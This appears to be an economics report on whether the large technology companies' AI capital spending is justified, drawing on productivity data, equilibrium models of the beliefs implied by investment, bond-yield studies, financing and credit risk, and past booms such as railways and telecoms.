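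Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, as Axios (2026) reported. He attributes the rise in output per hour mainly to heavier use of existing capital, such as longer factory runs and fuller hotels. Industries that use a lot of AI have had faster productivity growth since before the pandemic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, agree that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity has been small so far. They finished most of their analysis in June.

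In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, just under 70% said their firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, expects productivity gains to lag behind adoption. He argues that for every dollar companies invest in technology they can see and count, they are likely to spend another $9 or $10 on training and reorganization, most of which doesn't count as output. If a firm reassigns five of its 100 employees to redesign its work around AI, its measured productivity falls by about 5% until the redesign raises output.

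AI's early effects on productivity should appear first in the information sector, which includes software publishers and data centers, because programmers use AI more than almost anyone. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But the sector also rents out the new data centers, which employ very few people relative to their revenue, so some of the gain may come from the hardware. Finance and professional services are also highly exposed to AI but own far fewer data centers, so if productivity growth sped up there too, better use of AI would be a more likely explanation than more equipment.

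## What expectations would justify the spending?

AI has had little measurable effect on US productivity so far, but companies are spending as if they expect a large gain. Economists can work backwards from the spending to estimate how large a gain would justify it. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter did this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and concluded that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

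### From capex to a belief about productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar it spends only just breaks even. That dollar has to earn the return investors require, which they put at 15% a year, and make up for the value the equipment loses, which they put at 25% a year. It must therefore bring in 40 cents a year. (The break-even rent of a GPU depends on the same two costs.) Companies put equipment to its most valuable uses first, so each extra dollar earns less than the one before. They stop buying when

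α × (z ÷ K)^(1 − α) = r + δ

Here K is the stock of equipment, z is productivity, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of equipment (one third), r is the required return and δ is the share of its value that equipment loses each year. The left side of the equation is what the last dollar of equipment earns in a year. The amount of equipment companies want rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity doubles, they have to double their equipment before the last dollar's earnings fall back to 40 cents. If they bought 2.7 times as much equipment and productivity didn't change, the last dollar would earn only about 21 cents a year, less than the 25 cents it loses in value.

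The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced what wore out, they owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. Their capex from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including Wachter and Wachter's own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. Suppose the companies raised their stock to m times its old size in 2024 and then maintained it for three years:

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

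The bracketed terms are replacement in 2024, the expansion, and three years of replacement for the larger stock. Solving for m gives 2.7. The companies' October guidance would add about $40 billion to the 2026 figure, which barely changes the result.

If each dollar of capital earned 40 cents a year, the larger stock would have to earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation, up from about $250 billion in 2022. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter stresses that the 2.7 figure applies to the AI sector, not the whole economy. She thinks it would be unusual for so many large listed companies to triple their productivity together, though not for one to do so.

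### What it would mean for GDP

In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, productivity in the AI sector rises 2.7-fold and then stops rising, which leaves GDP about 5% higher than it would have been. To allow for more breakthroughs, they add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and a separate 50% chance of one in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP, percentage points | Capex per year afterwards |
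|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5 | $0.4 trillion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20 | $1.2 trillion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58 | $3.2 trillion |

The paper's introduction puts output growth in the top scenario at about 40 points, while its abstract and conclusion put it at 58. The other numbers in the paper support 58. AI starts at 3.1% of output, and Wachter and Wachter hold the output of the other 96.9% fixed. If AI's share rises to 38.7%, the rest of the economy makes up 61.3%, so total output rises from 100 to 96.9 ÷ 0.613 ≈ 158. Growth of 40 points would put AI's share at only about 31%.

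The abstract's date of 2030 is too early for the top scenario. The 58-point figure is based on companies having finished building for a boom that arrives in 2030, but the paper also assumes that they close only a third of their equipment shortfall each year. In the interview, Jessica Wachter gave the date as "by the early 2030s."

Only the 5 points are derived from the spending. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% for the coin flips because it represents the greatest uncertainty, not because of any evidence in the companies' accounts. The probability-weighted average of the three scenarios is about 26 points, and more than half of that comes from the highest one. Anyone who thinks two more booms are much less likely than 25% should expect far less growth from the same capex.

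In the moderate scenario, capex falls by about 60% from its 2027 level because companies have caught up and only need to replace old machines. So a sharp drop in capex around 2030 wouldn't prove the earlier investment was a mistake.

### Testing the 2.7

Wachter and Wachter calculated the result for slower depreciation in the table below. The other rows apply their equations to different inputs.

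| Change to the assumptions | Implied rise in AI-sector productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times |
| Capex in 2027 is no higher than in 2026 | 2.4 times |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 times |
| Companies build up their stock gradually | 3.5 times |
| Equipment costs 20% more, and buyers expect that to last | 2.9 times |
| Rivals' plans add up to 150% of the market | 1.8 times |

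The estimate is particularly sensitive to timing. The baseline assumes all the catching up happens in 2024, but most of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027, so the equipment has had less time to wear out. Adding the purchases year by year, and writing off a quarter of the stock each year, gives about $2.2 trillion of equipment at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the 2022 amount. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for later timing.

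The figure of 2.7 assumes that companies expect only to break even on the last dollar they invest. If they expect to do better, they must believe in a larger productivity gain. That would be true of a monopolist, which builds less than a competitive industry would in order to keep prices high, and of companies with cautious managers, which invest too little.

The calculation measures what managers believe has happened to productivity, and they may be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed, and the same method would have indicated a productivity boom then too. Jessica Wachter points out that those cables are now in use, but their later use did little to help the investors who paid for them. She accepts that she assumed investment was rational.

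The calculation assumes no race between rivals, but several companies may be building for the same future customers. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat it for each company as if that company would be the only survivor. The required gain ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle. This shows that each company needs a large gain, but not that all five can have one. If their plans added up to 150% of the market they will share, the justified capital stock would be a third smaller, and the implied gain would be 1.8 times. A company might also build unprofitable data centers to protect an existing business, such as search advertising, if losing that business would cost more.

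**Stable equipment prices.** Wachter and Wachter assume that a dollar of capex buys the same amount of equipment every year, even though memory became several times more expensive. At higher prices, companies get fewer machines for their money, but each machine has to earn more. If buyers expect the higher prices to last, the second effect is slightly larger, so the implied gain rises. But a company halfway through a project may pay more just to finish it, and that extra spending is weak evidence of how much the company expects from AI. Part of Amazon's extra $20 billion in July may be spending of this kind.

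Over longer periods, better chips make computing cheaper, which can raise spending even if AI doesn't become more capable. In this model, if the cost of a unit of compute fell by three quarters, companies would want to spend twice as much. Some of the 2.7 may therefore reflect progress in chips.

### A much lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI could profitably do within a decade, a little under 5%, by the average cost saving on that work, about 15%.

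About two thirds of the moderate scenario's 5.4-point rise in GDP comes from productivity, so its productivity gain is about five times as large. The full 5.4 points are nearly eight times as large because they also include growth from companies owning more equipment.

The gain Acemoglu estimates would raise GDP by roughly 1% once the extra equipment is included. By Wachter and Wachter's formula, a gain of that size justifies about $1 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2027. If he is right, the five companies are overspending by about $1.5 trillion.

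His figure is probably too low, because he relied on studies of much weaker models than those on sale in 2026. But Wachter and Wachter also make the spending easier to justify by assuming that AI companies keep all the gains. In practice, some of the benefit goes to customers, which raises GDP but doesn't help pay for data centers. When The Capitol Forum asked about this, Jessica Wachter agreed that leaving out benefits to other industries makes her GDP estimates too low.

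### Why aren't companies spending far more?

Epoch AI's GATE model would justify far more spending than the $381 billion the five American companies spent in 2025. In the model, investment buys more compute and better algorithms, these let AI do more of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment (*GATE*, 2025). Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

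The result is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI will eventually be able to do all of their work, reaching that point even one year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

Potlogea and Ho tested two assumptions that could lower the estimate. The first, that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, hardly changed investment in the first year. The second was a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. With both assumptions, the best level of investment was still about 15% of world output, or roughly 40 times what the five companies spent.

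Potlogea and Ho don't take these numbers literally. By default, the model predicted economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. The model leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work and the time other companies take to adopt new technology. Investors might also fear future regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits. They couldn't tell which of these best explains the gap, but they still treat the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

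Supply limits probably explain much of the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending. Nobody could have bought $25 trillion of AI equipment in 2025, because the factories to make it didn't exist. The model includes some costs of expanding quickly, but it evidently allows much faster growth than chipmakers can manage. The gap is therefore weaker evidence about investors' beliefs than it seems. Buyers sure of full automation would still bid up prices and sign contracts for later years. Actual buyers did both in 2026, but on a far smaller scale.

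### What bond yields add

Capex reflects the views of a few companies, while government bond yields reflect those of a much wider group of investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. A standard formula captures both effects:

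real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth in consumption

where θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of about 3%, and growth of 10% implies about 11%. Chow and colleagues concluded from low rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

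Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds at 2.7% in May 2026, which fits ordinary growth. If the formula is right, investors do not generally expect explosive growth, but they may still see a small chance of it. A 10% chance of 10% growth would add only about 0.8 percentage points to the rate, and many other things move bond yields by that much.

Changes in yields are a more direct test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading labs released major models. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The drop was concentrated in 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect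 from the formula if good news about AI raises expected growth.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes with those around 5,000 sets of random dates. Over 15 trading days on each side of a release, the fall was statistically significant, even after they corrected for testing many bonds. Over 30 days, it was significant only for the 17 good-news releases. Dropping any one date made little difference, but dropping certain groups of two or three removed the significance.

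Taken at face value, the formula would mean that investors became more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extreme outcomes, each time a lab released a better model. The implied changes are also implausibly large. Over 30 releases, they add up to a drop of about 1.5 points in expected annual growth or nearly three points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations.

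One possible expectation is that the gains from AI will go mostly to people who own shares. People who hold safe bonds may expect their wages to suffer, so they save more even though the economy grows faster. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, households compete for wealth before AI arrives, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

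Wealthy shareholders may also push rates down by saving much of their gains (the next section covers Ricardo Caballero's model of this). Faster growth may instead lower rates by making US government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of annual growth would cut the ratio of debt to GDP from about 120% to 65% over 30 years. But the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

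The formula may also treat growth too simply. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing." If AI brings new products worth saving for, not just more of the old ones, people who expect to be richer may still want to save.

AI may not have caused the fall in yields. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases but rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who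 would profit from it, or to unrelated news.

Bond yields don't show whether the capital spending is rational. Even in Wachter and Wachter's top scenario, with ordinary risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because a more uncertain future also makes people want safe assets.

### The beliefs that fit

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies are responding to a boom that has already happened, but companies also build for booms that might happen. In the paper's model, a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold boom the following year makes companies want 78% more equipment before they know whether the boom will come.

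The same equations show what else could explain the spending. In each row below, no boom has happened yet, and companies want 2.7 times their old stock of equipment only because a boom might come the following year.

| Chance of a boom | Rise in productivity if it comes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 4.9 times |
| 20% | 14 times |
| 10% | 33 times |

With a 10% chance of a boom, the last dollar of equipment earns about 21 cents a year if no boom comes and about $2.14 if one does. The average is (0.9 × $0.21) + (0.1 × $2.14) ≈ 40 cents, which is what the company needs. Spending that dollar is therefore justified, even though it has a 90% chance of losing money.

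A 33-fold rise is less extreme than it sounds because AI starts as a small part of the economy. With the equipment already in place, such a rise would bring the AI sector's output to about 45% of the pre-boom economy's total output. That is roughly what people mean by a takeoff, but a company could rationally spend at current rates even if it thought a takeoff was unlikely.

The spending is too high for a company that is sure the gains will be as small as Acemoglu estimates. It looks too low for one that is sure of full automation within a few years, though shortages of chips and power make that harder to judge. Between those extremes, capex is very weak evidence of which belief a company holds. A company that is certain its productivity will nearly triple and one that sees a one-in-ten chance of a takeoff could place the same order for chips.

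## What else can raise or lower the spending?

Capital spending depends on more than what companies expect from AI. They also build because a rival is building, because financing is cheap, or because a supplier or government helps to pay. They may cut back even while AI keeps improving, if lenders lose patience or new rules block chip sales.

### Fear of falling behind

Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion a year from a business such as web search, and each could spend $20 billion a year on AI. If only one spends the money, it takes $40 billion of the other's profit. If both do, neither gains customers.

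| Company's yearly profit, $ billions | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | 30 | 70 |
| Company doesn't build | 10 | 50 |

Building leaves a company $20 billion better off whether or not its rival builds. Both therefore build, and each ends up with $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would have had if neither built.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. Connor Minnaar, a bond investor at Manulife, told The Information that many builders are racing to open as much capacity as they can and treat financing costs as secondary.

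Very few companies are in this race. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) finds that companies with a positive view of AI account for all the growth in capital spending by listed American companies since early 2024. Most of that growth came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. These four watch each other closely and could easily overbuild together. But the race still depends partly on AI's prospects, because companies have little reason to fear a rival whose product doesn't work.

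### Cheap money, tax breaks and subsidies

Wachter and Wachter's formula implies that if investors accepted a yearly return of 12% instead of 15%, companies would want about 12% more equipment, even if the companies' view of AI stayed the same.

By October 2026, debt issuance for advanced computing had passed $680 billion, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Its share of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies rose from under 6% to about 31%. These figures come from the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, which Lichtenberg (2026) covers in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Government bond yields had risen by then, but the extra yield on corporate bonds was still below its long-run median, according to Yicai's summary of the report.

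High share prices also make it cheaper for companies to raise money. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $10 billion by selling 1% of itself, while one worth $500 billion has to sell 2%. The AI labs depend on high share prices more than the hyperscalers do, because they pay part of their compute bills with money from investors.

**Tax write-offs.** A US law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of servers from their taxable profit in the first year. The ordinary schedule spreads the deduction over six tax years. On $100 billion of servers, the deduction saves $21 billion in tax either way, at the 21% corporate rate, but getting it all at once is worth about $4 billion more to a company that requires a 15% return. That is equivalent to a 4% price cut, which by the same formula would raise the amount of equipment companies want by about 6%. The tax change therefore explains only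 a small part of the rise in capex. It has a larger effect on cash, because the company pays almost $17 billion less tax in the first year than under the ordinary schedule, and more in later years.

**Government support** can affect where and when companies build more than it affects how much they build. About three dozen US states exempt data centers from sales tax. A 6% tax on the $33 billion of servers and networking in a 1 GW site would cost about $2 billion, so an exemption can easily be the reason a company picks one state over another. The 2025 law raised the federal tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of the investment, but a factory qualifies only if construction starts by the end of 2026. That deadline gives chipmakers a reason to start early, whatever they expect from AI.

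### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which runs it on Nvidia's chips. Critics call such deals circular financing, because some of the suppliers' money comes back to them as sales.

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so chips it sells for $10 billion cost about $2.5 billion to make. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on those chips, Nvidia gets its cash back and keeps a $10 billion stake in the customer. When chips are plentiful, this circular financing creates a sale that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In a shortage, another buyer would have paid the same price, so the investment mostly changes who gets the chips and probably adds little to the number Nvidia ships. It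 could add more to orders for later years.

Suppliers also support their customers' borrowing. Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of the GPUs that smaller companies use as security for loans. If demand fell, a chipmaker could lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time. The Fed counted over $2 trillion of such guarantees and take-or-pay contracts at seven large technology companies, plus over $1 trillion of leases that haven't started. These are maximum amounts, mostly for things the companies may well want, so they are not a forecast of losses. But these commitments let a company with strong credit support a weak borrower's project without any immediate effect on its own balance sheet.

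### How a boom could pay off after prices fall

Investors may pay too much for AI shares, and their mistake may fund enough equipment to change the economy permanently. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, describes this possibility in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) as an alternative to the two usual views, that the share prices are justified or that they are a bubble.

1. High prices lead to more building. The stock of capital grows at a rate of ψ × log q − δ, where q is the market price of installed capital divided by the cost of building it, ψ is how strongly investment responds to that price, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out.
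2. AI capital does work that people used to do, so a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. They save more as they get richer, and so accept a lower return.
3. Normally each extra unit of capital earns less than the last, which eventually stops the building. But while there is still work for AI to take over, extra capital earns as much as before and its owners require less. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold between them.
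4. An economy that starts at the low level stays there if investors price capital correctly. To leave, it needs investors who believe that capital will earn more than it really does.
5. That optimism fades as results come in. If investors start by expecting x₀ too much, then after t years they expect x₀ ÷ (1 + ht) too much, where h is how fast they learn at the start.

The outcome depends on whether capital passes the threshold before investors' optimism falls too low. The boom needs less optimism as companies build. Suppose the optimism needed starts at four percentage points of yearly return and falls by one point a year, and investors begin six points too optimistic. If h is 0.5, the boom succeeds, because investors are still four points too optimistic after one year, when the boom needs three, and two points too optimistic after four years, when it needs none. If h is 2, the boom collapses,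 because investors are only two points too optimistic after one year, when the boom needs three.

Prices fall back whether the boom succeeds or fails, because q has the same value at the low and high levels. After a success, the capital remains, and wages are higher and interest rates lower than before the boom. After a failure, the extra capital gradually wears out. Wages never fall below their starting level in the model, and the owners who bought at the peak take the losses.

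Caballero doesn't estimate where the threshold is, so his model can't predict which outcome is coming. The model also depends heavily on rich owners saving more. Without that, the economy can settle at only one level. AI equipment also wears out quickly. If it loses a quarter of its value each year, less than half is left after three years, so a long pause in building could undo most of the progress towards the threshold.

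In the model, AI technology never improves, and output grows because companies install more of the same AI. A successful boom could therefore bring a takeoff driven by hardware, with no advance in capability. A failed boom would also start with high prices and surging investment, so early capital spending is a poor guide to which kind of boom is under way.

### Railways, telecoms and other booms

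Parekh gives the peak investment in each boom in the table below.

| Boom | Peak share of US GDP | What happened to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification | 0.5% | Some large utility groups collapsed in the 1930s |
| Internet and telecom | 1.1% | The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between 2000 and 2002 |
| Railways | 2.2% | Financial panics in 1873 and 1893 bankrupted many railways |
| AI | 3.6% | Not yet known |

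The AI figure looks high compared with Furman's 2.5% for data centers and their equipment. By his figure, the AI boom is only slightly larger than the railway boom. The Fed is more cautious still and thinks the pace of AI investment may soon pass that of the 1990s telecom boom.

Britain's railway boom was far larger relative to its economy, with spending of about 7% of GDP in 1847. Railway shares lost roughly two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The network still grew from about 2,000 miles to 6,000, and trains later carried much of the country's freight and passengers.

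Telecom investors were also right that their technology mattered. But many of them believed a claim, spread partly by the telecom company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the actual one. Companies laid so much cable that less than 5% of the fiber was in use in 2001. Equipment makers had made things worse by lending to their customers. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing, and some of them went bankrupt.

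Investors in both booms were badly wrong about when demand would come and who would profit from it. Rival networks competed on price, so much of the benefit went to their users. Predicting a takeoff is largely a matter of timing, so these booms are a reason for caution about using capital spending to date one.

Even the correct part of the prediction is less impressive than it seems, because people remember the booms whose technology succeeded. In the 1840s and 1850s, American companies built about 10,000 miles of toll roads out of wooden planks. Promoters expected the planks to last at least eight years, but they wore out in four or five, and most of the companies soon abandoned the roads.

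### When the cash runs out

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. Fitzgerald notes that $88 billion of that drop came in the latest quarter, when all but Microsoft had negative free cash flow. Amazon's yearly figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Nusca (2026), in *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth*.

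A company can have negative free cash flow even when all its investments are profitable. Suppose every dollar it spends on data centers brings back 40 cents a year for the next five years, or twice its cost. If the company spends $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion in three successive years, its free cash flow is minus $100 billion, minus $160 billion and minus $280 billion. Its free cash flow can recover if it just builds less.

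But it does make the companies depend on lenders. Analysts expect the four to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That is about $310 billion more than in 2026, and whatever higher operating cash doesn't cover has to come from savings, borrowing or new shares. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects the seven largest AI companies to have over $800 billion of debt by the end of 2026. Andy Jassy of Amazon told investors that the company can fund its plan.

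### When lenders pull back

Lenders have already become more cautious with weaker borrowers. All four high-yield data center bonds issued between July and early autumn sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. One came from CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta. CleanSpark had to pay 7.875% interest and accept 98.5 cents on the dollar, even though Meta has excellent credit.

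The price of insurance against default has risen too. On November 24, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost over $1.2 million a year, and insuring the same amount of Oracle's cost about $356,000, according to 金融界's *AI信贷担忧升温，CoreWeave股价跌近12%* (2026). A rough conversion to a yearly chance of default is

chance of default ≈ insurance premium ÷ share of the debt that lenders would lose

If lenders would lose 60% in a default, the premium for insuring CoreWeave's debt implies a 20% chance of default each year, or about two thirds over five years. Oracle's premium implies about 26% over five years. These estimates are probably too high, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking on risk. As of mid-October, none of the companies whose premiums had jumped had defaulted or signaled that they might, according to Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026).

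Tighter credit still adds little to the hyperscalers' costs. The extra yield investors demand on their bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points in 2026. On the nearly $160 billion of bonds they had issued by early autumn, that adds about $400 million a year in interest, or about 0.05% of their capex. Tight credit is therefore a much more immediate threat to the neoclouds and developers that build for the hyperscalers than to the hyperscalers themselves.

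Monthly borrowing totals are a poor guide to how much lenders are willing to lend. Parekh reports that AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, but 金融界 reports that large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in a single week at the end of October.

Some of the caution has causes other than doubts about AI, so spending can fall while the models keep improving. Higher government bond yields make every long project more expensive. Lenders also became wary when Oracle tried to delay its obligations at a New Mexico site because the power supply was late. Local opposition has held up building in Texas and Virginia.

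### Export controls and slower training

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments, and estimated that it lost $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Controls like these reduce spending in China, but when chips are scarce, other customers can buy many of the chips Chinese companies would have bought. World spending may then barely change, and American capex may rise.

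Restrictions on hardware haven't stopped progress. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier US export rules. V3 was competitive with leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

AI labs might also choose to slow training for safety. Fitzgerald forecasts a trillion dollars in 2027 if there is no serious "pacing" of the AI market. But a voluntary delay by one lab would have little immediate effect on spending. Final training runs take only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, or roughly 5% of its total compute, and the company could use that capacity for customers or experiments instead. It would still owe rent under its contracts.

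A lasting pause across the industry would reduce new orders much more. An analyst could easily misread the drop, because labs would be most likely to slow down if their models were becoming dangerously capable. Capex would then fall just as the evidence for a takeoff was getting stronger.

### A bubble or a shortage?

People who think AI spending is a bubble point to vanishing cash flow, circular financing and customers that lose money. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks AI capital spending may peak in 2026, or at least pause. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring.

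If demand falls short, losses could spread far beyond a few large companies. In May, the San Francisco Fed concluded that those companies would bear most of the cost, but its data ended in September 2025, before much of the recent borrowing. Lichtenberg reports that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders now hold the riskier parts of data center debt, and that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centers and related borrowers. A credit crunch could stop even projects that would have made money.

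The other side has better evidence about current demand. Most of the telecom companies' fiber was unused, whereas cloud companies are turning customers away and old GPUs rent for more than they cost to own. Cloud revenue is also growing faster than the AI labs' spending alone can explain. The three largest clouds took in about $40 billion more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $160 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's annual compute bills have risen by perhaps $50 billion to $60 billion, and part of that went to other suppliers.

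Customers may want more computing than anyone can supply at today's prices, even if companies are building more than customers will pay for in 2028. Meta told investors that its AI model, Muse, is very expensive to run, and that the company expects to cut the cost more than tenfold in the next year so that Muse can become profitable. Until it does, heavy use of Muse shows that people like it, but not that they would pay what it costs to run.

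The following data would help to separate a bubble from a lasting shortage.

| Data | In a bubble | In a lasting shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accelerators in use after the 2027 deliveries | Falls even as rents drop | Stays high |
| Yearly earnings of data centers built in 2024 and 2025, before depreciation | Well below 40 cents per dollar spent | 40 cents or more |
| Share of the labs' costs that their sales cover | Stays low or falls | Rises towards 100% |
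| Orders from buyers without a supplier's investment or guarantee | Fall when credit tightens | Keep growing |

Companies don't publish the earnings of individual data centers, and only the suppliers know how many orders they are supporting. The labs' accounts are the easiest to check, but so far they give conflicting evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its costs, while OpenAI's covered about 43%.

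## Does more spending on compute produce more capable models?

Spending more on compute usually makes AI models more capable, but it probably accounts directly for only a quarter to a half of recent progress. Better algorithms account for most of the rest. Their contributions are hard to separate because labs need compute to find better algorithms.

Several decisions come between buying a chip and improving a model. A cloud company decides which customers get its chips. A lab that rents some of them divides its share between serving customers, running experiments and training models. The lab's algorithms then determine how capable a model it gets from a training run. ("Algorithms" here covers anything that gets more out of the same number of calculations, including model design, training methods and better data.)

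### How the labs divide their compute

The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Counting in H100-equivalents weights each chip by its speed compared with Nvidia's H100.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | How the lab divides them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (90% range: 1.25–2.2 million) | About half R&D and half inference in 2025 |
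| Anthropic | About 1.2 million | About 60% R&D and 40% inference in 2025; less than a third inference in the first half of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Probably a little under 2 million | Unknown |

The Google figure is the roughest. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation. It puts about half its AI compute into Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of Gemini, and DeepMind shares the other half with Google's recommendation systems and other internal uses.

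Anthropic's total is also uncertain because it relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's data center power, but Anthropic's reported compute bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

### Spending, hardware and algorithms

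Effective compute is the amount of compute a lab would need to match its new model using its old algorithms. It grows for three reasons:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × gain in compute per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a lab doubles its spending, gets 35% more compute for each dollar, and needs only a sixth as much compute as before to reach a given level of capability:

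2 × 1.35 × 6 ≈ 16

The lab's effective compute grows 16-fold, or about four doublings. Spending contributes one doubling, cheaper computing 0.43, and algorithms 2.58, so their shares of the growth are about 25%, 11% and 64%. Counting doublings measures growth on a log scale, so the contributions can be added. This scale also suits AI because each tenfold increase in training compute has tended to bring a roughly similar improvement.

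The three factors are illustrative, and the shares change a lot with different ones.

| Spending | Compute per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute | Shares of growth, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.35 | × 6 | × 16 | 25%, 11%, 64% |
| × 2 | × 1.35 | × 3 | × 8 | 33%, 14%, 53% |
| × 4 | × 1.35 | × 3 | × 16 | 50%, 11%, 39% |

The first and last rows have the same total growth, but algorithms contribute most in one and spending contributes most in the other. A fourfold rise in spending is realistic for a leading lab. Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

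The gain in compute per dollar also varies. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically improved by about 30% a year. In 2025, hyperscalers' capex grew 70%, while the amount of new compute companies installed grew 2.7 times, which implies a gain of about 60% (2.7 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 1.6). Some of that gain may have come from hyperscalers spending a larger share of their budgets on chips. Rising memory prices reduce the gain. If a new server does 60% more work than the old one but costs 40% more, compute per dollar rises by only 14%.

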